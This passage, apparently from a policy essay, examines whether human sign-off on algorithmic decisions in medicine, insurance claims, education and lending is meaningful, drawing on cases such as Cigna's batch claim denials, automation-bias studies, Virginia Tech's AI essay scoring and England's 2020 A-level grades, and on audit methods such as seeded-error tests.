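EU law classifies medical device software by the decisions it informs. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess a device in any of these classes before it is sold, and under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, that requirement also makes AI in the device high-risk.

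Rule 11 is written on the assumption that someone else makes the decision, and software doesn't get a lower class for that reason. The blood-thinner program would be at least class IIa even if it explained every dose perfectly. Its class could well be higher, because a wrong dose can kill.

South Korea's AI Basic Act lists health care and medical devices among its ten high-impact areas. But doctors usually make the diagnosis and sign the prescription, so if the ministry applied its January briefing literally, nearly all medical AI would no longer count as high-impact, and those two areas would be almost empty. The ministry may not have intended this, since the briefing's examples came from hiring and lending.

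| Rule | Dose recommendation with its reasons shown | AI that marks suspicious spots on mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Not a device, if it meets the other conditions | Device |
| EU Rule 11 | Class IIa or higher | Class IIa or higher |
| Korean briefing, read literally | Not high-impact if a doctor decides | Not high-impact if a doctor decides |
| Korean graded guideline | Depends on severity, the doctor's real contribution and other factors | Depends on the same factors |

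### 1.2 seconds per claim

American health insurers also make medical judgements when they refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to review these refusals. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews.

Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared each billed test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for it. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusal. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patient files, and one described clearing 50 claims in ten seconds. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors'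 time, compared with 25,000 hours if each refusal had taken five minutes.

Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would appeal at all.

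Cigna called the coverage misleading. It said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to the company, it pays 94% of the claims in the process automatically, and patients who used an in-network doctor shouldn't be billed for the rest. Cigna also said that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that its medical directors review the claims that don't match.

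Matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna may be right that it isn't AI. In that case, a law limited to AI might not cover PxDx. The procedure is still a useful test of human sign-off, because a doctor can approve a batch of refusals just as quickly whether the software behind them is simple or advanced.

Cigna could argue more convincingly that people made the real decision when they wrote the list, and the software only applied it. The UK privacy regulator's draft guidance accepts a similar argument for simple rules, such as which payment cards a shop takes. This might be enough for chemical peels, which are on Cigna's list, but it works less well for a blood test whose value depends on what the doctor suspects. It also implies that the medical director's signature added nothing to the decision.

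### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide even if a medical director "pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

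A judge deciding such a motion must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. But it rejects, as a matter of contract, the idea that a doctor's click makes the software's decision the doctor's own. Cigna won on other points. Three plaintiffs couldn't pursue their complaints about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that the process hadn't handled their claims, and they had no evidence that it had. Like applicants below a hiring cut-off, they had little way to find out what the software had done.

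The case is still far from a judgment. Another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that they were sharing witnesses with a similar suit in Connecticut. Under their proposed schedule, written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action would finish in March 2027.

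### California's instruction to read the file

Before 2025, California already allowed only a licensed clinician competent in the particular medical issue to refuse care as unnecessary. Cigna said its process met this requirement because doctors made the refusals. A newer law, in force since January 2025, makes that defence harder (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024).

SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor can't do this without opening the file. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by calling its product code matching. It also covers reviews after treatment.

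Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* understates the law by describing it as a ban on relying "solely" on AI. An insurer could comply with such a ban by having its doctors add one small consideration to the software's answer, without reviewing the patient's history.

The clinician's decision is an oversight duty here, and it doesn't replace the insurer's other duties. The insurer must still review the tool's performance periodically, let regulators inspect it, and make sure it doesn't judge patients solely from data about groups. Software can still approve claims by itself, so Cigna could keep paying its 94% automatically. Doctors would then spend their time on possible denials, where a mistake would hurt the patient.

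SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum time for review, so an insurer could have its doctors open each file, look at it for ten seconds and sign. A court might well find that the doctors hadn't "considered" anything, but someone would have to bring the case.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Cigna's doctors had never met the patients and, according to the former employees, didn't see their records. A radiologist reading a scan is in a much better position to disagree with software. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists do so.

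Researchers had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
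|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them had the image, so they could independently review the basis for the suggestion. Even the most experienced group, with more than 15 years' practice on average, got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

The size of the drop calls for some caution. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have graded those 12 cases unaided. The most experienced group had only five people. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers, which may have made it easier to accept a machine's suggestion.

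A 2025 experiment on brain scans found that experience offered more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable either way. The study was small, but it gives hospitals some reason to care about who does the reviewing, and an approval log that records only "reviewed by a radiologist" would leave out the reviewer's experience.

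### A trial in which AI decided how many people looked

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For 1,000 women, that means roughly 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, which fits the trial's reported 44% reduction in workload.

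AI-supported screening did well in the trial, which randomised almost 106,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises the trial's three analyses. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), examined whether AI-supported screening had missed cancers that came to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported system was no worse by the trial's standard. It also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5%.

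The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. But it is still much stronger evidence than a reading experiment with planted errors, because the researchers followed up real patients.

A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so by the Korean briefing's wording a person made every final decision. But the AI's score determined which women's scans got a second reader. If a scan with a tumour got a low score and the only reader missed it, no second radiologist would catch it. No person approves that earlier decision, just as no person approves the rejection of applicants who fall below a shortlist. In Sweden, it took a randomised trial to find out that the arrangement worked. Judging the two systems by their number of human readings would have favoured the one that found fewer cancers.

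### What happens to the reviewer's skill

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI that points out possible growths during the examination raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

A Polish study published in 2025 examined how doctors who had become used to such a system performed without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

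The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats it as a signal to investigate, which seems right. But if the effect is real, it's a problem for any rule that relies on a professional's ability to review. The FDA's fourth condition concerns the software's design, which can stay the same for years while the doctors who use the software get worse at spotting its mistakes.

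### Wrong advice from language models

Mammography and colonoscopy systems analyse images, so they don't qualify for the US exemption. It suits programs that read a patient's notes and recommend a diagnosis or treatment in words, which language models can now do. There is less evidence on these programs. Sánchez describes a trial in which a language model's erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Their general training evidently didn't equip them to reject a particular wrong answer.

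Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. But there is another reason to doubt that the fourth condition works well for language models. A doctor can check the formula and numbers behind a dosing calculator's result, but a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis, and that justification need not reflect how the model reached it. Showing the doctor more reasons might then make the error more convincing. A maker could test this before sale by giving doctors some wrong recommendations, with the reasons displayed, and counting how many they reject, but the exemption doesn't require it.

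### When the AI does better alone

Besides adding too little to the AI's answer, the doctor may make it worse in some tasks. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. That model dates from 2023 and current ones are far stronger, so the problem is unlikely to have gone away. The result also fits the wider finding that people working with AI tend to do worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

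The gap is smaller in image reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, which counted as no worse. One radiologist with AI found 4% more than the two radiologists. A hospital might reasonably keep the radiologist for that difference, or might prefer to give the radiologist other work.

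Under the Korean briefing, a hospital that let a model diagnose by itself could avoid the high-impact duties by having a doctor make the final decision, even if the quality of diagnosis fell from 92% to 76%.

The trial of written cases doesn't justify letting the AI decide alone wherever it scores better, because someone had already examined each patient and selected the facts. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the patient is confused about which pills they take, but a model working from the notes would not have that information. A system with good average results can also fail in a particular hospital. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model already in clinical use, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin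 toss.

A better criterion would classify a system by what a wrong output could do to the patient, as Rule 11 does, and not by whether a human makes the decision. The maker or hospital would then have to show how well the arrangement it uses performs, whether that is AI alone, a doctor with AI, or AI that sends some scans to a second reader. Device law can already handle AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, which met the targets set in advance for the FDA.

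This approach also fits the reasoning behind the FDA's fourth condition. A model so good that doctors should rely primarily on it falls outside the exemption, and its maker must meet the requirements for a medical device. The doubtful cases are the exempt programs, whose makers can cite a doctor's ability to check the advice without showing that doctors catch the mistakes.

Where a doctor's final say makes diagnoses less accurate, a law could still require doctors to examine the patient, explain the result, and hear objections, without requiring them to approve each output. It could also require someone to compare the system's results with what later happened to patients, which is how a hospital would discover problems like those with the sepsis model.

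## Education: marking, placement and admissions

In education, it is hard to tell whether a human reviewer is catching an AI's mistakes or just agreeing with it. Two experienced teachers can disagree in good faith about the mark an essay deserves, and a university that turns down an applicant usually never learns how that person would have done there. A hospital, by contrast, can compare a diagnosis with what later happened to the patient.

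### What the three regimes cover

South Korea's AI Basic Act lists student assessment only up to secondary school. Software that marks school exams is therefore in a listed area, but software that helps a university choose its students would have to fall under another heading. Two headings in CSET's translation might apply. One gives hiring and loans as examples, and the other is for decisions by public bodies, which might cover a state university.

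A university could reply that the legislature meant to leave universities out, because its heading for education stops at secondary school. This is a fairly good argument about the wording, but it leaves out the stakes, since a university place can matter more to someone than most school tests. A university that built its own software could also argue, as the Korean banks might, that it doesn't "provide" AI to anyone.

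The EU's AI Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education, at all levels: deciding on admission, evaluating what students have learned, assessing which level of education suits them, and watching for cheating during tests. The European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish feedback from marks that count. Under the guidelines, a system that proposes exam grades is high-risk, while an app that corrects a student's pronunciation isn't. A learning assistant that writes progress reports to help students improve becomes high-risk if the teacher also uses the reports to set end-of-term grades.

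The Commission's treatment of placement tools conflicts most directly with the Korean briefing. These tools recommend, for example, whether a new student should join the beginner or the advanced class, or how much support a child with special needs should get. The Commission accepts that teachers make the final decision but still classifies the tools as high-risk, because a poorly designed one could misclassify students and harm their long-term prospects. This worry is sensible, because a student wrongly put in the beginner class never gets the advanced work that would have shown the mistake.

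The duties for these uses do not start until December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* notes. A rejected applicant could use that right to ask a university what role the system played in its decision.

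California's privacy rules treat decisions about education enrolment and opportunities as significant decisions, and cover them unless the human involvement meets the state's three conditions. The rules apply to businesses, so they matter more to a for-profit college than to a state university.

### Three jobs for AI in an admissions office

An admissions office can use AI to sort files, to score essays, or to check the score that a human reader gave.

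| Job | Korean briefing, if admissions are covered at all | EU draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications by programme and finding duplicates | Not high-impact | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Scoring essays, with staff deciding on admission | Not high-impact, because a person decides | High-risk |
| Checking a human reader's score | Not high-impact, because a person decides | Probably high-risk |

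Sorting files is harmless only if the categories are neutral. The Commission would deny the exemption to software that ranks files or labels them as more or less useful, because staff might then never open those rated lowest.

The last row is the least certain, because the EU exempts AI that improves work a person has already completed. In the Commission's example, a proctor suspects a student of cheating in an online test. AI analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports whether they fit known patterns of cheating, and the proctor then decides what to do. The Commission counts this as improving completed work, but a proctor with a suspicion hasn't completed anything, and the report may determine whether the student faces a formal investigation. The example also seems to conflict with the Commission's own condition that an improvement shouldn't change the position of the people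 affected.

A European university could cite the proctor example to defend an AI that checks essay scores. It would still have to explain why a check that can change an applicant's score is only an improvement. It would also lose the exemption if scoring the essay counted as profiling the applicant.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, has used AI for this third job since the admissions round that opened in August 2025. The previous round drew a record 57,622 first-year applications, 10.2% more than the year before, according to Virginia Tech (2025). Each applicant submits four short essays, and one person and one AI model now read and score each essay, instead of two people. Fortune (2025) reports that the university spent three years developing the model, which it trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

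According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a third person used to read an essay if the first two readers' scores were more than four points apart on a 12-point scale. Now one person and an AI score each essay, and a second person reads it if their scores are more than two points apart.

With four essays from each of 57,622 applicants, the old system needed about 461,000 human readings, not counting third readings. The new system needs about 230,000, plus the second readings. At two minutes per reading, the university would save up to 7,700 hours.

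Virginia Tech stresses that the AI only confirms the human score and that admissions staff make every final decision. Applicants are much better off under this system than in a hiring process where software rejects most people before anyone reads their files. A person reads every essay, so the human review is more than a formality, unlike Cigna's batch signatures.

The AI determines which essays get a second human reader. Every essay used to get two, but now an essay gets only one if the AI agrees with the first reader. AI had a similar power over mammograms in the Swedish screening trial. Researchers in that trial could count the cancers the system missed, but an admissions office has no equivalent count of underrated essays.

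Suppose one reader would score an unusual essay 11 and another would score it 6. Under the old system, a third person would have settled the difference. Now much depends on which of them reads it first. If the first reader gives it 11 and the AI gives it 7, a second person reads it. If the first reader gives it 6 and the AI gives it 7, the score stands and the reader who would have given it 11 never sees it. A model trained on past scores may well lean towards the typical judgement, so the tighter threshold doesn't necessarily catch more of the essays on which readers disagree.

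The university doesn't explain in its announcement or FAQs how it combines the human and AI scores when they are close enough not to need review by another person. The method determines how far the AI can influence the score itself. If the human score stands, the AI can change a result only by triggering that review. If the university averages the two scores, a two-point gap moves an essay's score by one point, and four such gaps move an applicant's total by four points out of 48, which could matter to someone near the cut-off. Under an influence test, whether the software is regulated might therefore depend on whether the university averages the scores.

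It is also unclear whether anyone rereads the essays later. The staff who make the admission decision may see only the scores, alongside school grades and the rest of the file. They would then be making a real decision about the applicant but could not tell if an essay score was wrong. That step would satisfy the Korean criterion whether or not they reread the essays.

Other universities may adopt something similar. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Fortune that several colleges had contacted the university about the technology but were worried about a backlash.

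### The A-level grades of 2020

England has already had such a backlash, over a formula that used no modern AI. Universities base their offers on A-levels, the exams that most English students take at about 18. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade students.

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have got and the student's rank within the school's entry. The exam boards then applied Ofqual's statistical model, which predicted how many of each grade the school should get, based on its results in earlier years and how this year's students had done in previous exams. The boards assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

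Suppose a school entered 20 students for mathematics, and the model predicted two A* grades, five As, eight Bs and five Cs. The student ranked eighth got a B, even if the teacher had predicted an A. The teacher could have ranked that student higher, but only by moving another student down. Teachers therefore controlled the order of the students but couldn't change how many received each grade.

Ofqual decided against simply accepting the teachers' grades because they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9% (Ofqual, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020). Some schools had also graded more generously than others, so accepting the grades would have been unfair to students at stricter schools.

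Of the 718,276 A-level grades, 58.7% matched the teacher's prediction, about 39% were lower and 2.2% were higher. The 58.7% figure overstates the teachers' influence. In large groups, the model used their rankings of students but not their predicted grades, so a match could simply mean that the model had produced the same grade.

The teachers' grades carried more weight in small groups, where past results were too few for a reliable prediction. Of the schools and colleges offering mathematics, 9% had groups that small, compared with 70% of those offering German. The share of students with an A or better rose by 0.8 percentage points in mathematics and by 13.3 in German. The same official process therefore gave human judgement much more influence over grades in German than in mathematics.

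### Whether a person had decided

The day before students got their results, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) assured them that every grade was based on teachers' judgements, "either wholly, or in combination with the statistics". That was true, but it would also have been true if the statistics had almost entirely determined the grades.

In a privacy statement, Ofqual (2020) acknowledged "automated elements as well as human elements" but concluded that, for the purposes of Article 22 of the GDPR, the grades were not based solely on automated processing. Its reasons were that teachers had determined the predicted grades and the rankings, and that responsible officers at the exam boards would check the results and could refuse to sign them off.

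In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *ICO acknowledges GDPR concerns over A-level results scandal*, the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, reported Ofqual's position that automated decision-making "does not take place when the standardisation model is applied". The ICO didn't endorse this position and said it would keep monitoring the situation. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) pointed out that the claim seemed to conflict with Ofqual's own mention of automated elements. The two statements are consistent only if "automated decision-making" means decisions with no human involvement at all. IAPP's *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-level controversy*, by contrast, described the grades as the outcome of a computer algorithm.

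Ofqual's first reason has some merit, because a teacher who ranks 20 students is judging each of them, unlike a clerk who types in incomes. But the teachers finished their rankings before the formula ran and couldn't correct the grades it produced from them. The exam board officers could reject the results, but they didn't know the students and mostly examined totals and anomalies. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found limited human review of individual results before they came out, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems.

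Under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, a reviewer should consider each person's case while the outcome can still change, so the mathematics grades would probably count as solely automated. The Korean briefing would lead to the opposite result because an officer signed off the grades, even though school assessment is on the Korean list and the formula could lower the grades of students across a whole country. Ofqual also insisted that the model used no artificial intelligence, so an AI law might not have covered it anyway.

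The sign-off didn't protect the students, and the protest after results day helped them more. England soon replaced the calculated grades, giving each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

### Why nobody can easily say who was right

Ofqual had tested its model by comparing its predictions for 2019 with the real exam grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of students. Ofqual considered this comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. Ofqual could not run the same test for 2020 because the students never sat the exams.

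People disagree about what makes a good essay. *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), from AACSB, an association that accredits business schools, compared AI and human scores in five disciplines. The AI agreed with the human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. Agreement was weaker on one criterion, which combined recognising biases, considering other perspectives and addressing ethical questions into a single score. The human raters also disagreed with each other on this criterion, so a reviewer who overrode the AI would have had no agreed score to rely on.

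Human and AI scores that usually agree can also diverge when students change how they write. The testing company ETS found that its automated scorer, e-rater, rated AI-written essays more highly than people did. ETS's *AI-assisted writing* explains that e-rater was trained on human essays, in which good language usually came with good thinking, whereas AI-written essays can have good language without good thinking. Virginia Tech's language model may not share this weakness, but it was also trained on past essays, and applicants can now use chatbots to write theirs. The two-point threshold would catch a badly inflated score only if the human reader wasn't impressed by the same fluent prose.

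AACSB's and ETS's comparisons measure how closely machine scores match human ones. A rule about human review needs evidence of what markers do after seeing the machine's score, which these comparisons don't provide. Radiologists did badly when they saw wrong suggestions. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but there is no equivalent test for an essay score, so a marker may move towards the AI's score without anyone being able to show that the result is a mistake. Virginia Tech could reduce this risk by hiding the AI's score until the reader has entered one, and by hiding both scores from the second reader. It hasn't stated in its published description whether it does this.

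An essay score is only one part of an admissions decision. An applicant with an underrated essay may still get in on excellent grades, and one with an overrated essay may still be refused. So even a complete list of wrong scores wouldn't show an admissions office how many decisions the errors changed.

A college can learn little about the applicants it refused from the good results of the students it admitted. Employers have the same problem with people below a hiring cut-off. If the human reader of an application and the AI both underrate people who write in a second language, for example, most of those people will study somewhere else, and the college won't see their results.

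## How to test whether human review is meaningful

Mistakes are easier to identify in lending than in university admissions because some errors in a loan file are clear-cut. For example, the software may have counted a debt twice or applied a rule that the bank dropped last year. A bank can therefore test whether its officers notice such errors. Most of the evidence that organisations offer for human review is easier to collect than this kind of test result, but weaker.

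### What makes a reviewer effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. It describes three ways to do this, each harder than the last. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and override wrong outputs, or rely on the system selectively enough that the two together do better than either alone. A loan officer who signs off recommendations is mainly there to detect errors. A law that required the third would set a harsh standard, since people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

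*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a reviewer needs. "Causal power" means that the reviewer can actually change the outcome, and "epistemic access" means knowing enough about the case to see the risk and what would avert it. "Self-control" is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which an exhausted or bored reviewer may lack. "Fitting intentions" means wanting to do the job properly.

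Legal definitions of meaningful involvement commonly cover the reviewer's power and knowledge. Intentions are harder to write into law, and Sterz and colleagues find little about them in the EU's AI Act. Intentions still matter, because an officer with training, authority and the full file may approve everything if the officer's bonus depends on volume. Documents showing that this officer was able to review a case don't prove that the officer reviewed it.

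### Authority and training on paper

The easiest test is to review job descriptions, procedures and training certificates. Auditors like this evidence because they usually agree on whether it exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks of whether operators can supervise a system and step in, whether the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and whether it records the system's actions. These checks can identify organisations that never gave their reviewers the power to disagree with the system.

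Checks of written policies and training records can't identify a reviewer who has the power to change decisions but doesn't use it. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concerns a hiring tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO, the UK regulator, counts the red rejections as solely automated, though the manager would pass a check based on paperwork alone.

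Documentary evidence is also easy to manufacture. An employer can buy an online course on automation bias, have everyone click through it, and add a sentence about authority to the job description. A more useful course would include wrong outputs for trainees to find, because Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people recognise them later. The employer could then show test results too.

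### Time per case

The time a reviewer spends on a case limits how much attention it can have received. The 1.2 seconds per claim reported in Cigna's documents is too short for meaningful review, so no further test is needed.

An average review time can hide the same problem. Suppose a loan officer spends ten seconds on each of 90 files and half an hour on each of the other ten. The average is a little over three minutes, which seems tolerable for a simple loan, but 90 applicants got almost no review. An auditor should therefore look at the whole distribution of review times, and separately at the times for cases the software recommended refusing. In the ICO's case study, the average for all candidates would hide how little time the red candidates got.

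Some short reviews are proper, because an officer can see in five seconds that an application lacks a signature. Review times are also easy to inflate. Software that disables the "approve" button for two minutes would lengthen them without making anyone read the application.

### What a 3% override rate can hide

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It is probably the easiest figure for managers to report. Suppose a loan team overrides 30 of 1,000 recommendations, or 3%, and that 32 of the 1,000 were wrong, though the bank doesn't know this.

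An attentive team might correct 27 of the 32 wrong recommendations and mistakenly change three good ones. Another team might change 30 at random without reading the files, perhaps because a manager said a lower number would make the regulator suspicious. On average, a random 30 would include about one of the wrong recommendations.

| | Attentive team | Team that changes cases at random |
|---|---|---|
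| Recommendations overridden | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 27 | 1 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 3 | 29 |
| Wrong decisions without review | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 60 |

Both teams had the same 3% override rate, but the attentive team removed three-quarters of the errors, while the random team nearly doubled them. The rate would also be 3% if the software had made 200 mistakes and a mediocre team had found 30 of them. Nobody can say whether 3% is too low, too high or about right without knowing how often the software is wrong.

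Reviewers given a target for overrides might plausibly make random changes to meet it. Sterz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel "needed", and a target would give them another reason to do so. A team could also meet the target harmlessly by changing trivial details, such as cutting a €5,000 credit limit to €4,950.

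In its early thinking, the UK regulator, the ICO, wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with the system and couldn't demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Agreement alone was not treated as proof of inattention. A low override rate is a sensible reason to look more closely. If a bank distributes files at random and the team overrides 3%, an officer with 200 files should have about six overrides. An officer who reviewed like the rest of the team would have none only about once in 440 times, so a zero is a good reason to talk to the officer. The officer may still be right to agree with the system, and the colleagues may be overriding it too readily.

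### Written reasons

The ICO's audit toolkit recommends a log of overrides with the reasons for them. Reasons can show that a reviewer connected the decision to the facts of the case, which neither a timestamp nor an override can. An auditor could test this by removing the names from a loan officer's reason for a refusal and trying to match it to the right file among five refusals. "Insufficient creditworthiness" would fail the test because it fits all five.

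Logging only overrides can discourage reviewers from making them. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who have to file a report after overriding may let a wrong output stand when they rightly suspect a problem but doubt they could explain it well. Asking for reasons whether reviewers override or accept an output would help, but it would require a great deal of writing.

An officer can also accept the recommendation first and then search the file for a good reason to give. A chatbot can find and write that reason, and its text would pass the matching test. The most convincing reasons cite something the software never had, such as what the applicant said on the telephone, and an auditor can check that the call took place.

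### Sixty planted errors

All these tests measure signs of review, not whether reviewers catch mistakes. Relying on naturally occurring mistakes to measure that is slow and imprecise. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, an auditor would have to recheck 500 files to find about ten errors. If the officers had caught seven of the ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

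The bank can instead plant errors. In a seeded-error test, it puts known wrong recommendations among the ordinary ones and counts how many the officers reject. Suppose it plants 60 and the officers catch 45:

catch rate = seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors shown = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different result, so the bank should report a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the catch rate, *n* the number of seeded errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

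(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. To get that precision from natural errors at a 2% error rate, the bank would need about 3,000 files.

The formula assumes that each planted error is a separate trial of the same ability, which is generous because officers can differ in ability. Suppose six officers each saw ten planted errors. Five caught 43 of their 50 between them, and the sixth caught two of ten. The team's rate is still 75%, but an applicant whose file goes to the sixth officer has much less protection than that rate suggests.

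The choice of planted errors matters at least as much as their number. A bank can plant a misread income or a recommendation that breaks its own lending rules, because those are wrong whatever one thinks about risk. Refusing someone with an 86% chance of repaying wouldn't work as a planted error, because one file isn't enough to determine whether the refusal was right.

Testing whether reviewers catch bias is harder still, because a refusal that looks reasonable by itself may belong to a pattern that shows only across thousands of files. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that anyone who tests whether people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. One possible test uses pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender and gives the two files in each pair to different officers. This would show whether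 the team's final decisions favour men, but not which officer should have objected to a particular refusal.

### Why false alarms count

An officer who objects to every recommendation would catch all 60 seeded errors. An officer who objects to three-quarters of the recommendations without reading them would catch about 45, as many as the team in the example did. So the bank also has to count false alarms, meaning objections to correct recommendations.

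Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two factors that a catch rate combines. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, accuracy depends on how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they give one of the two answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply this to people who oversee AI. They define *sensitivity* as how well a reviewer detects errors, and *response bias* as the reviewer's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence.

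We can think of each file as making the officer suspicious to some degree. Wrong recommendations usually arouse more suspicion than right ones, though not always, and the officer objects when suspicion passes some threshold. Training may improve sensitivity, which is the officer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. A warning from the boss may only lower the threshold, so that the officer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

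The usual measure of sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z*( ) converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes about 0.67. Suppose the bank also includes 200 recommendations that independent experts have confirmed are correct.

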